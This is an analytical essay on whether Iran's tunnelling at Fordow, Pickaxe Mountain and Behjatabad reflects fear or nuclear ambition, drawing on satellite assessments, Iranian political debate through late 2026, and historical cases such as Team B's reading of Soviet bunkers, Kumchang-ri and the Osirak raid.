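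In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was still not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not authorized the program he suspended in 2003. She added that Iranian officials were discussing nuclear weapons more openly, and that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without such weapons, according to Jewish Insider's *Gabbard* (2025). Tollast reports that pressure on Khamenei to restart the program had probably grown, according to the same assessment.

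These judgments are estimates, based on better information about buildings and uranium than about one leader's intentions. But they cover 18 years and several administrations, including some that would have found the opposite conclusion more convenient.

### Nuclear hedging as a third explanation

Nuclear hedging, or keeping open the option of building a bomb, fits Iran's record after 2009 better than either a peaceful program or a dash for a weapon. A June 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that Iran was deliberately staying just below the threshold, able to make a weapon quickly without openly violating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

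Burial is essential to hedging, because an option to build a weapon is worth little if an enemy can destroy it in one night. Hedging also explains Iran's odd mix of cooperation and defiance at Fordow. Iran could allow inspections and even stop enriching uranium there, because it would still be able to start again. It refused to close the plant because that would have weakened this ability. After the deal broke down, enriching to 60 percent shortened Iran's path to a weapon and gave it something to bargain with.

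Passive defense does not explain the whole history. If the archive is genuine, Iran was trying to build bombs between 1999 and 2003, and the tunnel at Fordow dates from those years. The period from 2003 to 2009 is in dispute. Albright and colleagues think that Iran shrank its weapons program without ending it and kept building Fordow to make weapon-grade uranium, though they also make the more cautious claim that Iran at least wanted the option. Wanting the option is nuclear hedging, which is compatible with the American judgment that the program had stopped.

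Hedging is also consistent with both fear and aggression. Iran's leaders had seen what happened to Iraq and may have wanted protection against invasion, but they may also have wanted others to hesitate before resisting Iran's allies and proxies.

Offering Iran protection from attack in exchange for giving up the option to build a nuclear weapon might help tell these motives apart. The 2015 deal offered trade instead. A government hedging purely out of fear would have been unwise to trade its means of protection for oil revenue, so Iran's refusal to close Fordow reveals little about its ambitions. Nobody has made Iran an offer that would test its motives, and after the American withdrawal from the deal in 2018, it is hard to imagine a security guarantee from Washington that Tehran would believe.

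Hedging is itself dangerous because it looks more like breakout as the hedge improves. In February 2025, FDD's *Steps to Weaponization* (2025), from a think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, estimated that Iran needed only days to enrich enough uranium for a first device and perhaps six months to build a crude one. FactCheck.org's *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability* (2025) describes how Donald Trump and Gabbard appeared to disagree that June about whether Iran was close to a weapon, though Gabbard insisted that they were saying the same thing. They could both have been right, since a state can be very close to a bomb without having decided to build one. Israel attacked that month without waiting for such a decision, and it justified the war by how little time Iran would need to build a bomb.

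## What did Iran do after its buried sites were bombed?

The attacks of June 2025 wrecked Iran's enrichment plants but did not hit its newest tunnels, at Pickaxe Mountain near Natanz. In the year and a half since, Iran has left most of the wreckage alone and kept inspectors away from it. It has also kept building at Pickaxe Mountain and started another mountain complex at Behjatabad. A second war began in February 2026. By November, senior clerics wanted Iran to consider leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which it promised not to build nuclear weapons, though Iran had announced no decision to build a weapon.

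The table shows the pressure on Iran alongside its construction work. Most of the dates for Pickaxe Mountain come from CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026). Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, describe the bombed plants as they stood in November 2025.

| Date | Pressure on Iran | Building work |
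|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Sabotage, probably Israeli, of a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz | Iran begins a replacement inside Pickaxe Mountain later that year |
| Early 2025 | Several months before the June war | Iran starts a security wall around Pickaxe Mountain |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan | Work continues at Pickaxe Mountain |
| December 2025 | Between the two wars | Iran clears ground at Behjatabad |
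| January 2026 | Between the two wars | Activity at Pickaxe Mountain starts rising to a record |
| 28 February 2026 | The second war begins | Work continues at both sites |
| 17 June 2026 | The two governments sign a memorandum of understanding | Construction at Pickaxe Mountain continues at a high rate |
| July 2026 | Trump threatens Pickaxe Mountain, and the United States reimposes a naval blockade | Two of the entrances have much heavier protection than in September 2025 |
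| November 2026 | Trump says any new strikes would hit Pickaxe Mountain | Behjatabad has at least four active tunnel entrances |

### How Pickaxe Mountain began

Iran started the Pickaxe Mountain project in response to sabotage. In July 2020 a fire broke out in the centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz. CSIS reports that Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of the nuclear program, promised a larger and more modern hall "in the heart of the mountain near Natanz", and construction began that year. Iran had been content with a surface building until somebody destroyed it, which fits the spiral reading better than any other evidence about Pickaxe Mountain.

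Iran did not dig a new tunnel after every attack. In June 2021 a drone struck a plant at Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Iran moved some of the manufacturing to the Isfahan complex and repaired the plant, which stood until the bombing of 2025.

The size of the new halls is harder to explain by sabotage alone. Iran said they would hold a plant that could assemble several thousand centrifuges a year. Albright and colleagues cite their institute's estimate that the halls are also big enough for an enrichment plant. Even an assembly plant would worry a rival, since centrifuges are the main equipment an enrichment plant needs.

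The timing of the security wall gives little support to either reading. Iran started building it before the June war but after Israel destroyed Taleghan 2, a site linked to weapons research, in autumn 2024.

### What Iran repaired and what it left in ruins

At Fordow, the Americans targeted the ventilation shafts instead of trying to break through the mountain. According to CSIS, they dropped twelve bunker-busting bombs above the shafts, sending later bombs into the holes made by earlier ones so that the blast would reach the centrifuge hall. Two more bombs hit Natanz. At Isfahan, where tunnels probably held much of Iran's most enriched uranium, cruise missiles struck the entrances.

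Five months after the bombing, soil still blocked the entrances at Fordow, and the debris at Natanz had not been cleared. Iran had scattered at least nineteen large cooling units around the Natanz site, probably so that another raid would not destroy them all. It had lost the plant that made uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran could not enrich uranium in any significant way or make many centrifuges.

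Iran built two thick barriers outside the northern entrance of one of the Isfahan tunnels. They stop a missile from flying straight at the door, so vehicles now have to reach it by a curved road. The institute thinks this tunnel is the most likely place for something very valuable, perhaps the enriched uranium or a new enrichment plant that Iran declared just before the June war.

The other exceptions are more troubling. Crews cleared debris at three or more bombed sites that the institute associates with weapons work, either to salvage equipment or to remove evidence. Iran had also nearly finished rebuilding Taleghan 2, which now contains a large cylindrical chamber that could be a vessel for containing the explosive tests a bomb designer needs. These repairs fit the deterrence reading, but they were also much easier than rebuilding the uranium plants, which would take imported equipment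 that sanctions forbid. Iran may therefore have chosen them partly because they were feasible.

Analysts disagree about whether the bombing sped up work at Pickaxe Mountain. CSIS compared images from 30 June and 30 September 2025 and found that Iran had stepped up construction. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, judged that the work was in line with activity before the war and saw no acceleration. They also disagree about the security wall, which CSIS lists among the changes after the strikes but Albright's institute dates to early 2025. The dispute matters because the spiral reading predicts that Iran would build faster after an attack.

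### Construction in 2026

CSIS used radar satellites, which can detect new hard surfaces and heavy traffic, to compare six years of activity at Pickaxe Mountain. Road activity was higher in 2026 than at any earlier time. Iran laid concrete over roads and entrances and removed the heaps of excavated rock. CSIS thinks most of the tunneling is over and that builders have moved on to the interior.

The record therefore shows traffic and finishing work, but it does not show that Iran dug deeper because of the bombing. The surge began in January 2026, seven months after one war and a month before the next. Fear of another attack may have sped up the work, but a tunnel complex begun in 2020 would eventually have reached this stage anyway.

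The timing of Behjatabad fits the spiral reading better, and Cook reports that the Institute for Science and International Security considers the pace of work there unusually fast. The analyst Sam Lair thought the site could be a missile base because of its location and because its tunnel entrances resemble those at other Revolutionary Guards sites. If he is right, Behjatabad is further evidence that Iran expects to be bombed, but it reveals almost nothing about whether Iran wants a nuclear weapon.

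The memorandum of June 2026 looked like a chance to see how Iran would behave under less pressure, but the calm lasted only a few weeks. Iran promised to "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program" and then kept building at Pickaxe Mountain. FDD's *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) treats this as a breach. Iran could argue that construction was already part of the status quo, though the United States could reply that moving a site toward completion changes it.

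On 13 July Trump told a radio host that "we'll probably give Pickaxe a shot relatively soon", according to The News International's *Trump says the US could strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain ‘relatively soon’* (2026). He made similar threats in September, October and November. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Iran : Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible* (2026) reports that on 26 November he said the United States could announce the target in advance because Iran could do nothing about it.

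Iran can respond by putting more concrete in front of the doors, as CSIS expected it might. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has planned a live-fire test that sources told CNN was linked to bombing deep sites, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran said to step up work at Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). This resembles the contest between heavier bombs and deeper tunnels in the story of Upland and Lowland.

Threatening a site for more than four months without striking it is poor policy under either model, because it alarms a frightened Iran and gives an aggressive Iran time to finish the work.

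### What analysts know about Pickaxe Mountain

CSIS considers three uses for the site likely: the centrifuge assembly plant that Iran announced, an enrichment plant, or workshops for other steps toward a weapon, such as turning uranium into metal. It thinks the site cannot yet enrich uranium. Construction was continuing, security inside the perimeter had not increased, and the vehicles and equipment in the images all seemed to belong to builders.

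Israeli intelligence reportedly told the Americans that Iran had moved centrifuges and centrifuge parts into the mountain in the autumn of 2025. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute this. Iran could store centrifuges in a tunnel without being able to run them there, so the Israeli claim and the CSIS judgment could both be true.

Trump said in September that Washington had detected activity at the site, but in November he said it had seen no "real activity", according to Khaama Press' *Trump Warns Iran Over Possible US Strike on Pickaxe Mountain*. The November statement agrees with CSIS if he meant nuclear work, but contradicts the satellite images from the summer if he meant work of any kind.

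Inspectors could settle much of this, but they have never entered the mountain. The IAEA has asked for information and access, and Iran has reportedly never replied. In September 2025 President Masoud Pezeshkian correctly said that satellite images could not show what was happening there, and he said inspectors should come and look, although his government was keeping them out.

The reported depths conflict, partly because they measure different things:

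- Cook puts the facility at up to 100 meters underground.
- CSIS cites outside estimates of 80 to 100 meters but doubts them, because they rely on the volume of excavated rock. A tunnel that slopes down produces about as much rock as a level one of the same length.
- FDD says only that the site is deeper than Fordow.
- Homeland Security News Wire's figure of up to 145 meters is the height of the ridge above the entrances, which is not necessarily the depth of the halls.

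The largest American bunker-busting bomb can reportedly penetrate 60 meters before it explodes, so on any of these estimates it could not reach the halls by itself. The same was true of Fordow, but the ventilation shafts there offered a way in. Whether Pickaxe Mountain has a similar weakness may matter more than another 20 meters of granite. Iran has had time to study the Fordow strike, and CSIS thinks it would try to apply the lessons.

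### The debate about leaving the treaty

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the second war, American and Israeli strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. Iran had long cited his fatwa (religious ruling) against nuclear weapons as proof that it did not want them. On 8 March the Assembly of Experts, the 88 clerics who choose the supreme leader, unanimously elected his son Mojtaba, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran : l'Assemblée des experts veut examiner une sortie du TNP* (2026). As of mid-November, Mojtaba had not appeared in public since taking office and had not stated a view on his father's ban.

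Business Recorder's *Iran’s nuclear doctrine not likely to change, foreign minister says* (2026) reports that ten days after the election, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said he expected no significant change in Iran's opposition to nuclear weapons, but cautioned that Mojtaba Khamenei had yet to express a view. Later that month a lawmaker announced a bill to leave the NPT. Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* explains that a state leaving the treaty must give three months' notice and describe the extraordinary events that have endangered its supreme interests. Iran could easily cite its two wars as such events.

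In August Mohsen Rezaei, a former Revolutionary Guards commander, became secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, and within days he asked why Iran should not seek a bomb. He was more careful on 7 November, when, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«مجلس خبراء القيادة» الإيراني يطالب ببحث الخروج من معاهدة حظر الانتشار*, he said that Iran had taken no "new decision" to change its nuclear doctrine, but that the question would be open if another war broke out. He did not know whether Iran would then stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Four days later he ruled out sending any enriched uranium abroad and said that Iran would use it for nuclear-powered ships and submarines.

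On 12 November the Assembly of Experts called it an unavoidable necessity to examine withdrawal from the treaty, revise the defense doctrine and establish "the necessary deterrence capabilities". The Assembly cannot take Iran out of the treaty, and it did not ask for a bomb in the statement as reported in Tehran Times' *Assembly of Experts calls revision of Iran's defense doctrine an inevitable necessity*. But these clerics chose the supreme leader and supervise him, so their view carries more weight than another motion in parliament.

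The Assembly also warned against concessions to Washington, arguing that any sign of surrender would encourage the enemy to demand more and attack again. This is the deterrence model, with the United States as the aggressor. If American officials reason the same way about Iran, each government will believe that only its own firmness restrains the other.

Some powerful Iranians disagree with the clerics. Pezeshkian and the former president Hassan Rouhani still support a peaceful nuclear doctrine, according to a New York Times report cited in The Insider's *Совет экспертов Ирана заявил о рассмотрении выхода из Договора о нераспространении*. Reformists also question whether Rezaei has the authority to announce policy. Iran International quotes the former lawmaker Mahmoud Sadeghi reminding Rezaei that he is the council's secretary, not its president, a post Pezeshkian holds.

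The talk of withdrawal may also be a bargaining tactic. Analysts told DW that threatening to leave could give Iran more leverage than leaving would. The newspaper Kayhan, which a representative of the supreme leader supervises, urged officials to stop flatly denying that Iran would build a weapon, arguing that ambiguity is a better reply. An Iranian government might take this advice whether it wanted only to be left alone or was secretly preparing a bomb.

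### The case that force created the demand for a bomb

On the spiral reading, Iran had kept the ability to build a nuclear weapon without building one, and its leaders learned from the bombing that this was a mistake. Inspectors were still visiting the enrichment plants in June 2025, but that did not protect the plants. Iran was also attacked twice while it was holding talks. Fortune (2026) reports that the new leaders have little faith in any agreement with Trump and may be preparing for another assault. They could reasonably conclude that only a weapon would have prevented the attacks.

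Iran's break with the inspectors fits this account. In July 2025 Pezeshkian approved a law that effectively ended cooperation with the IAEA. In TRT Global's *Gantung kerjasama dengan IAEA, apa langkah seterusnya untuk Iran dan program nuklearnya?*, the political analyst Ghoncheh Tazmini attributes the break to a collapse of trust caused by coercion and armed attack, not to a rejection of the treaty. Iran was also afraid of spies, which would make it reluctant to show foreigners where it keeps its uranium. Rasanah's *Iran’s War Doctrine After the 2025 Conflict With Israel* reports that in August 2025 Iran executed Rouzbeh Vadi, a nuclear researcher whom it accused of passing secrets to the Mossad during meetings in Vienna.

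Support for a bomb has also become more open with each round of violence. In October 2024, nearly 40 members of parliament asked for a doctrine that would permit nuclear weapons. After the June war, 71 members signed a similar letter. In September 2026, according to ABC Color's *Crecen en Irán los llamados a desarrollar el arma nuclear* (2026), 130 members called for Iran to reconsider its membership of the treaty. The requests differ, so the rising numbers are only a rough guide.

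The killing of Ali Khamenei is probably the best evidence for this view. As late as March 2025, American intelligence agencies said he had not authorized a weapons program. Esmaeil Baqaei, a foreign ministry spokesman, said in November 2026 that the United States and Israel had assassinated the author of the fatwa against nuclear weapons. Baqaei has an obvious interest in blaming Washington, but the strikes did remove the man whose ruling stood in the way of building them.

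### The case that force exposed an old aim

On the deterrence reading, the wars changed what Iranian officials were willing to admit but not what they wanted. Iran had worked on weapons before 2003 and had enriched uranium to 60 percent before anyone bombed its enrichment plants from the air. It had also been secretly building another enrichment plant, according to Albright and colleagues, and told the IAEA about it only on the eve of the June war.

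Calls for a bomb also came before the June war. Stimson Center's *Iranians Debate Whether Its Time to Develop Nuclear Weapons* describes a reader poll that the news agency Tabnak ran in autumn 2024. Two-thirds of the 66,000 respondents favored developing nuclear weapons. A poll of volunteers is poor evidence of public opinion, but Tabnak is affiliated with Rezaei, so his associates had been raising the question for almost two years when he asked it in August 2026.

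Defenders of this reading can also argue that the fatwa was a weaker restraint than it looked. According to Iran International, the 71 lawmakers wrote that it covered the use of nuclear weapons, but that building and stockpiling them "as deterrence is another matter". Asharq Al-Awsat, however, describes the fatwa as also banning their production and storage. If politicians could reinterpret the fatwa so easily while its author was alive, it may never have been a serious obstacle.

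The strongest part of the case is that Iran could barely enrich uranium five months after the June war. Before the war, it was perhaps a week away from its first batch of weapon-grade uranium. A government that openly demands a bomb but has no working centrifuges may be less dangerous than one that has thousands of centrifuges and quietly keeps the option of building a bomb.

The bombing did not eliminate Iran's means of building a nuclear weapon. About 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent remain unverified, and Iran may have built centrifuges before the war that it never installed. CSIS, whose analysts are not sympathetic to Tehran, argues that bombing Iran every few months is unsustainable and that only a verifiable agreement is likely to last. The United States also has a limited stock of its largest bombs.

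The evidence for old aims is weakest on why Iran had them. The calls for a bomb in 2024 came before the June war, but not before Israel's threats. Arab News' *Iran says nuclear weapons have no place in its nuclear doctrine* reported that in April 2024, after tensions with Israel spiked, a Revolutionary Guards commander warned that Israeli threats could push Iran to review its nuclear doctrine. He may have been describing fear or making a threat of his own.

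### Why the order of events cannot decide

Both readings predict that Iran would dig after being bombed, so the tunnels it dug afterward are nearly useless as evidence of its aims. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an observer puts the chance that a state is aggressive at 0.3. After an air raid, an aggressive state would dig with probability 0.9 and a fearful one with probability 0.85. Seeing a new tunnel should then raise the observer's estimate only to about 0.31.

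The attacks have also been so frequent that almost everything Iran built after 2020 came after one attack and before another. The January surge at Pickaxe Mountain could be a late response to the attacks of June 2025, preparation for those of February 2026, or neither.

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Militant Republic of Iran* argues that the men who rose to power after the strikes, Rezaei among them, are at least as aggressive and uncompromising as those they replaced. If so, Iran's stated aims may have shifted more because new people took charge than because existing leaders changed their minds. Supporters of a firm policy can cite this as proof that Iran's rulers are dangerous, while critics of that policy can reply that the strikes put those rulers in power.

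On the evidence so far, both accounts are partly right. Iran wanted the option of a bomb before June 2025, and the wars have made more of its leaders willing to say openly that it should build one. Nobody outside the leadership knows whether the wars have also made Iran more likely to decide to do so.

More evidence could help distinguish between the accounts. Engineering records would show when Iran decided to build Behjatabad, and whether it designed Pickaxe Mountain for enrichment from the start. A 2020 design for an enrichment plant at Pickaxe Mountain would show that Iran wanted to enrich there before the air raids. Records of Ali Khamenei's last months could show whether he had changed his mind about a weapon after June 2025, and what reasons he gave. Inspectors could establish when any centrifuges entered the mountain, but this would be weaker evidence because Iran might have moved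 them there for safekeeping.

The United States could also test Iran's motives by easing the pressure in steps. It could lift part of its blockade in return for a count of the uranium at Isfahan, then offer more relief for access to Pickaxe Mountain. A government that mainly feared attack would have reason to continue if the first step did not lead to bombing, while one that mainly wanted a weapon would probably take the relief and stop before the inspectors reached anything important.

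Swan, Schmitt and Bergman report in *Iran targets ships, downs US drones as Strait of Hormuz fighting escalates* that Iranian drones and missiles struck at least fifteen commercial ships in the second half of November, although Iranian officials privately say they do not want to restart an all-out war. On 1 December, Trump said the United States was no longer looking for an agreement and would keep the blockade "as long as we need", according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

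## How have readings of other buried sites turned out?

The records that would settle the argument about Iran are closed, but in a few older disputes outsiders later got better evidence. American analysts argued in the 1970s about what Soviet bunkers meant, and retired Soviet officers eventually described their government's thinking. North Korea let Americans inspect a tunnel that Washington suspected was a nuclear site. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraqi sources have since shown what the raid did to Iraq's nuclear program. In the first two cases, the later evidence went against the alarmed reading of the digging, although North Korea's government turned out to be about as dangerous as its critics feared.

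### Soviet bunkers and shelters

In 1976 the Director of Central Intelligence let a group of outside experts, Team B, challenge the official estimates of Soviet strategic forces. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia, led the group. According to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the organizers deliberately picked people who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did, and gave them at most twelve weeks.

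American intelligence had by then identified more than 700 Soviet facilities hardened against nuclear attack. About half served the high command, the General Staff or major command headquarters. Team B believed that the six main headquarters of the missile forces could withstand a blast pressure of 1,000 pounds per square inch (about five pounds per square inch will wreck an ordinary house). Analysts had also found several hundred industrial sites with protected space for workers, and satellite photographs showed new shelters in built-up areas.

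Team B called the hardened command system "clear evidence of the Soviet desire to achieve a nuclear war fighting capability". Its argument depended on mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither superpower will attack if each can destroy the other in retaliation. A government that accepted this idea would have little reason to shelter its citizens. The Soviet Union was sheltering commanders, workers and some of the public, so Team B concluded that it was preparing to fight a nuclear war and win.

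The timing seemed to support Team B's reading. The Soviet Union stepped up civil defense at about the time it could foresee a treaty limiting missile defenses, and also began a large expansion of its missile force. Team B reasoned that once the United States had agreed to leave its cities undefended, Soviet shelters would protect only one side.

Civilian shelters are normally evidence for the spiral reading, but Team B treated them as evidence of aggression because they weakened the American threat to retaliate. They did have that effect, which is a good example of the security dilemma. But by this standard, almost anything a frightened Soviet government built would have looked aggressive.

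### The opposing view in American intelligence

The agencies never settled the dispute. Early in 1977, Bush sent officials an estimate that set out two arguments without choosing between them (*Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Bush)*). Both sides agreed that Soviet doctrine called for the ability to fight, survive and win a nuclear war, but they disagreed about whether Soviet leaders thought they could achieve that ability. On one view, hardening and civil defense were steps in a practical program to achieve superiority. On the other, Moscow took whatever advantages it could find but did not realistically expect to be able to win.

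An interagency study of Soviet civil defense came closer to an answer. Huntington (1977) summarized it for the White House in *Principal Findings and Political Implications of Interagency Study of Soviet Civil Defense*. Soviet leaders at all levels, about 110,000 people, had shelter space, but only 10 to 20 percent of the urban population did. The analysts estimated that an attack on economic targets with 2,200 American weapons would kill 50 to 70 million Soviet citizens if they had less than two hours to prepare, and 5 to 10 million if they had more than a week.

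Most of that improvement came from evacuating the cities, which would have made a surprise attack harder. The United States would probably have noticed millions of people leaving Moscow and Leningrad, and it could have put its forces on alert.

The agencies published their conclusions the following year in CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978). The report accepts that Soviet leaders probably thought their preparations would improve the country's chances of surviving a war. But it concludes that they could not be confident of how well the shelters would work, and that civil defense would not embolden them to run a higher risk of nuclear attack. Every fixed leadership shelter that analysts had identified was vulnerable to a direct hit. The number of city dwellers without shelter would also rise by 1985, because city populations were growing faster than shelter space.

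The calmer analysts did not find a smaller program than Team B had. Team B put the cost of civil defense at about a billion dollars a year, while the later study estimated that the main parts of it would cost about two billion to duplicate in the United States. The two figures may not cover the same things, but the dispute was more about how to interpret the shelters than about how many there were.

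Huntington expected both "the alarmists and the relaxers" to find support in the study, and its alarming numbers to lead to demands for more American civil defense. Such demands already existed. At congressional hearings in 1976, the opening speaker mentioned rumors of a "civil defense gap", and the Defense Department's *Civil Defense Policy, NSSM 244* (1976) called the American program inadequate. If the United States had built shelters on the Soviet scale, a Soviet counterpart to Team B could have cited them as proof that Washington was planning to win a nuclear war.

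Twelve years after Team B, the Pentagon still described the bunkers as a way to direct a nuclear war. Its account, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Underground Shelters Built for Soviet Leaders*, included quarters hundreds of meters below Moscow and a secret subway line to an airfield 17 miles away. Ordinary citizens had much worse protection. Time's *Moscow's Secret Plans* describes an accidental air-raid alert in Perm in 1988, when hundreds of thousands of people ran for shelter and found many doors locked and some shelters flooded or full of mosquitoes. Team B had seen no reason to doubt that the Soviet Union would hold its casualties to an acceptable level if it kept up its efforts.

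### What Soviet officers said afterward

The American researcher John Hines and his colleagues interviewed former Soviet officers, weapons designers and party officials as the Soviet Union collapsed and for a few years afterward. BDM, a Pentagon contractor, finished the resulting study, *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985*, in 1995. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published it with a summary of its findings in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

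Almost everyone Hines interviewed said the Soviet leadership had thought the United States was preparing a first strike. They also said their own side did not expect to win a nuclear war. A Defense Ministry study in 1968 found that the Soviet Union would lose even if it struck first. At a command exercise in 1972, officers told Leonid Brezhnev that an American attack would kill 80 million people. A general who was there remembered that Brezhnev trembled when told to push a button, and asked his defense minister whether it was definitely an exercise.

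The officers interviewed also gave a motive for some of the hardening. In the 1960s, Soviet missiles were so vulnerable that the country could hardly have retaliated after a surprise attack. The military therefore prepared to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. Later in the decade, political leaders insisted on making retaliation possible, partly by hardening the missile silos and improving the command system. If the officers were telling the truth, some of the hardening that alarmed Team B made nuclear war less likely, as Upland's tunnel might have done.

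Soviet analysts also made a mistake much like Team B's. Americans had taken heavily protected Soviet command posts as a sign of aggression, and the Soviets drew the same conclusion from lightly protected American missile silos. Satellite photographs showed that the silos had fairly thin covers and stood close together. Missiles that could not survive an attack seemed useful only for launching one, so the Soviet high command decided that they were first-strike weapons.

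Soviet fears of a first strike were partly correct. The American nuclear war plan consistently included an option to strike first if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was coming. Both governments feared preemption and prepared for it, so some of the hardening was a reasonable response to a real danger.

This evidence has serious weaknesses. Retired officers had an incentive to say they had served a defensive state, especially to an American whose government had just won the Cold War. They were also recalling decisions up to thirty years old. Many of them blamed the arms buildup on the defense industry, which shifted blame away from the military. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not persuaded that the industry had such a large role.

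The witnesses were also less independent than a list of names suggests. General Andrian Danilevich alone accounts for about a third of the BDM interview volume. Hines calls him "a very important collaborator" in his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995).

The officers were more believable when their statements did not flatter them. They admitted that the Soviet Union had sought superiority in long-range missiles, that preemption had remained an option until 1980, and that the country's top leaders were largely lazy and incompetent. Former American officials, who had no reason to flatter Moscow, generally agreed that the Soviets had believed in deterrence and had not thought they could win a nuclear war.

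The findings that Burr and Savranskaya summarize cover hardened missile silos, but the biggest gap is that they don't explain why Soviet leaders dug shelters hundreds of meters under Moscow. The obvious defensive reason would be fear of an American strike on the command system. The interviews make that motive likely, since these leaders expected a first strike of some kind, but the summary does not document it.

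Team B was therefore right that the Soviet Union had prepared to fight a nuclear war, and probably wrong that its leaders thought they could win one. Its error was to infer confidence in victory from preparations that frightened leaders would also have made. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends the group for warning analysts against "mirror-imaging", or assuming that a rival thinks as they do. That warning was sound, and the BDM analysts themselves found that American officials had come to underrate the chance of Soviet preemption.

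But the interviews do not support the whole spiral model. Hines found that the Soviet nuclear buildup responded relatively little to American actions, mostly for domestic reasons. The design bureaus kept producing missiles, and officials objected that cuts would cause unemployment. American restraint might have calmed Soviet leaders without slowing the buildup much.

Hines had worked among American analysts in the 1980s and remembered how badly the two camps argued. He thought that much of the evidence, even the most secret, was "profoundly ambiguous", and that both sides attacked anyone who said so more fiercely than they attacked each other.

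### The empty tunnel at Kumchang-ri

In 1998 American newspapers reported that North Korea was digging a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri (also spelled Kumchang-ni), and that American intelligence suspected it was for nuclear use. North Korea had promised to freeze its plutonium program in a 1994 agreement with Washington, so a secret plant would have been a serious violation. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), one argument for the nuclear reading was that workers were building a dam to store water for reactors.

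Kenneth Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, was skeptical. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, he pointed out that North Korea puts many kinds of facilities underground, as he had seen on his own visits. He also thought intelligence officials had leaked the story to influence American policy. He recommended asking for an inspection before drawing conclusions.

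NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* reports that North Korea first said the site was for storing food and demanded $300 million to let Americans see it. In March 1999 it dropped the demand. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States agreed to a pilot program to help North Koreans grow potatoes and continued to send food aid, which it insisted was purely humanitarian. Once the inspection was over, the World Food Program and other groups delivered 600,000 tons of food, which was worth roughly as much as the $300 million North Korea had first demanded.

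Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reproduces the State Department's account of the visit. A team of fourteen, including technical experts, spent three days at the site in May 1999. The North Koreans let them do everything the two sides had agreed on. The team found a large, unfinished and empty tunnel complex, and the Americans concluded that it was not a nuclear site.

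The empty tunnels did not show what North Korea had built them for. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) quotes the State Department spokesman James Rubin as saying that construction had not reached the stage at which any relevant equipment would be there. This answered the suspicion that North Korea had cleared out the tunnels before the Americans came, but it also meant that a future nuclear plant could have been just as empty. The tunnels held no food either, so the inspection did not confirm North Korea's own explanation.

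A second American team visited in May 2000 and found the complex unchanged, according to the State Department (2000). Critics argued that North Korea could still convert it later. That was possible, but the tunnel would have been a poor place to hide a reactor because American experts had measured it and expected to return.

Of the six tests for reading a buried site, access normally provides the strongest evidence in a state's favor. At Kumchang-ri that evidence was weaker because North Korea granted access in exchange for food aid. The country had suffered a famine in the 1990s, and its government might have shown inspectors an empty tunnel to get food, whatever it was doing elsewhere.

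North Korea was pursuing nuclear weapons elsewhere. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a uranium enrichment plant in an ordinary building at Yongbyon, its best-known nuclear center. The officials who suspected Kumchang-ri were wrong about the tunnel but right that the government was seeking nuclear weapons. Taking the empty tunnel as proof of North Korea's good faith would have been a worse mistake.

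### Iraq after the Osirak raid

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Israel believed that Iraq would use it to make material for nuclear weapons. The case helps test the claim that bombing a nuclear program drives it into hiding and makes it larger, but it isn't evidence about how to interpret tunnels, because the reactor stood above ground.

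Thirty years later, Braut-Hegghammer reassessed the raid in *Revisiting Osirak* using new Iraqi sources and found that it triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha, and that by 1987 Iraq was working on turning nuclear material into a weapon.

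Braut-Hegghammer's research also supports part of the case for the raid. Without the reactor, Iraq had to take a slower and harder route to a bomb. The program was grossly inefficient, and a decade after the raid Iraq was close to a weapon but did not have one. Defenders of the attack can say that Israel gained ten years, and that it could not safely have waited to see what Saddam would do with a working reactor.

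Critics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. If Iraq had used it for that, its foreign supplier would probably have noticed and stopped sending fuel. If so, the raid may have ended a project that was not leading to a bomb and given Saddam a reason to look for a better way to build one.

The ten years were useful mainly because Saddam invaded Kuwait at the end of them, in 1990, and the American-led coalition that drove him out also bombed Tuwaitha. Inspectors then dismantled the rest of the program, much of which foreign governments had known nothing about. If Saddam had stayed out of Kuwait, he might have had a bomb a few years later. The political scientist Scott Silverstone uses the term "preventive war paradox" for this danger that an attack can succeed militarily and still leave the attacker less secure in the long term.

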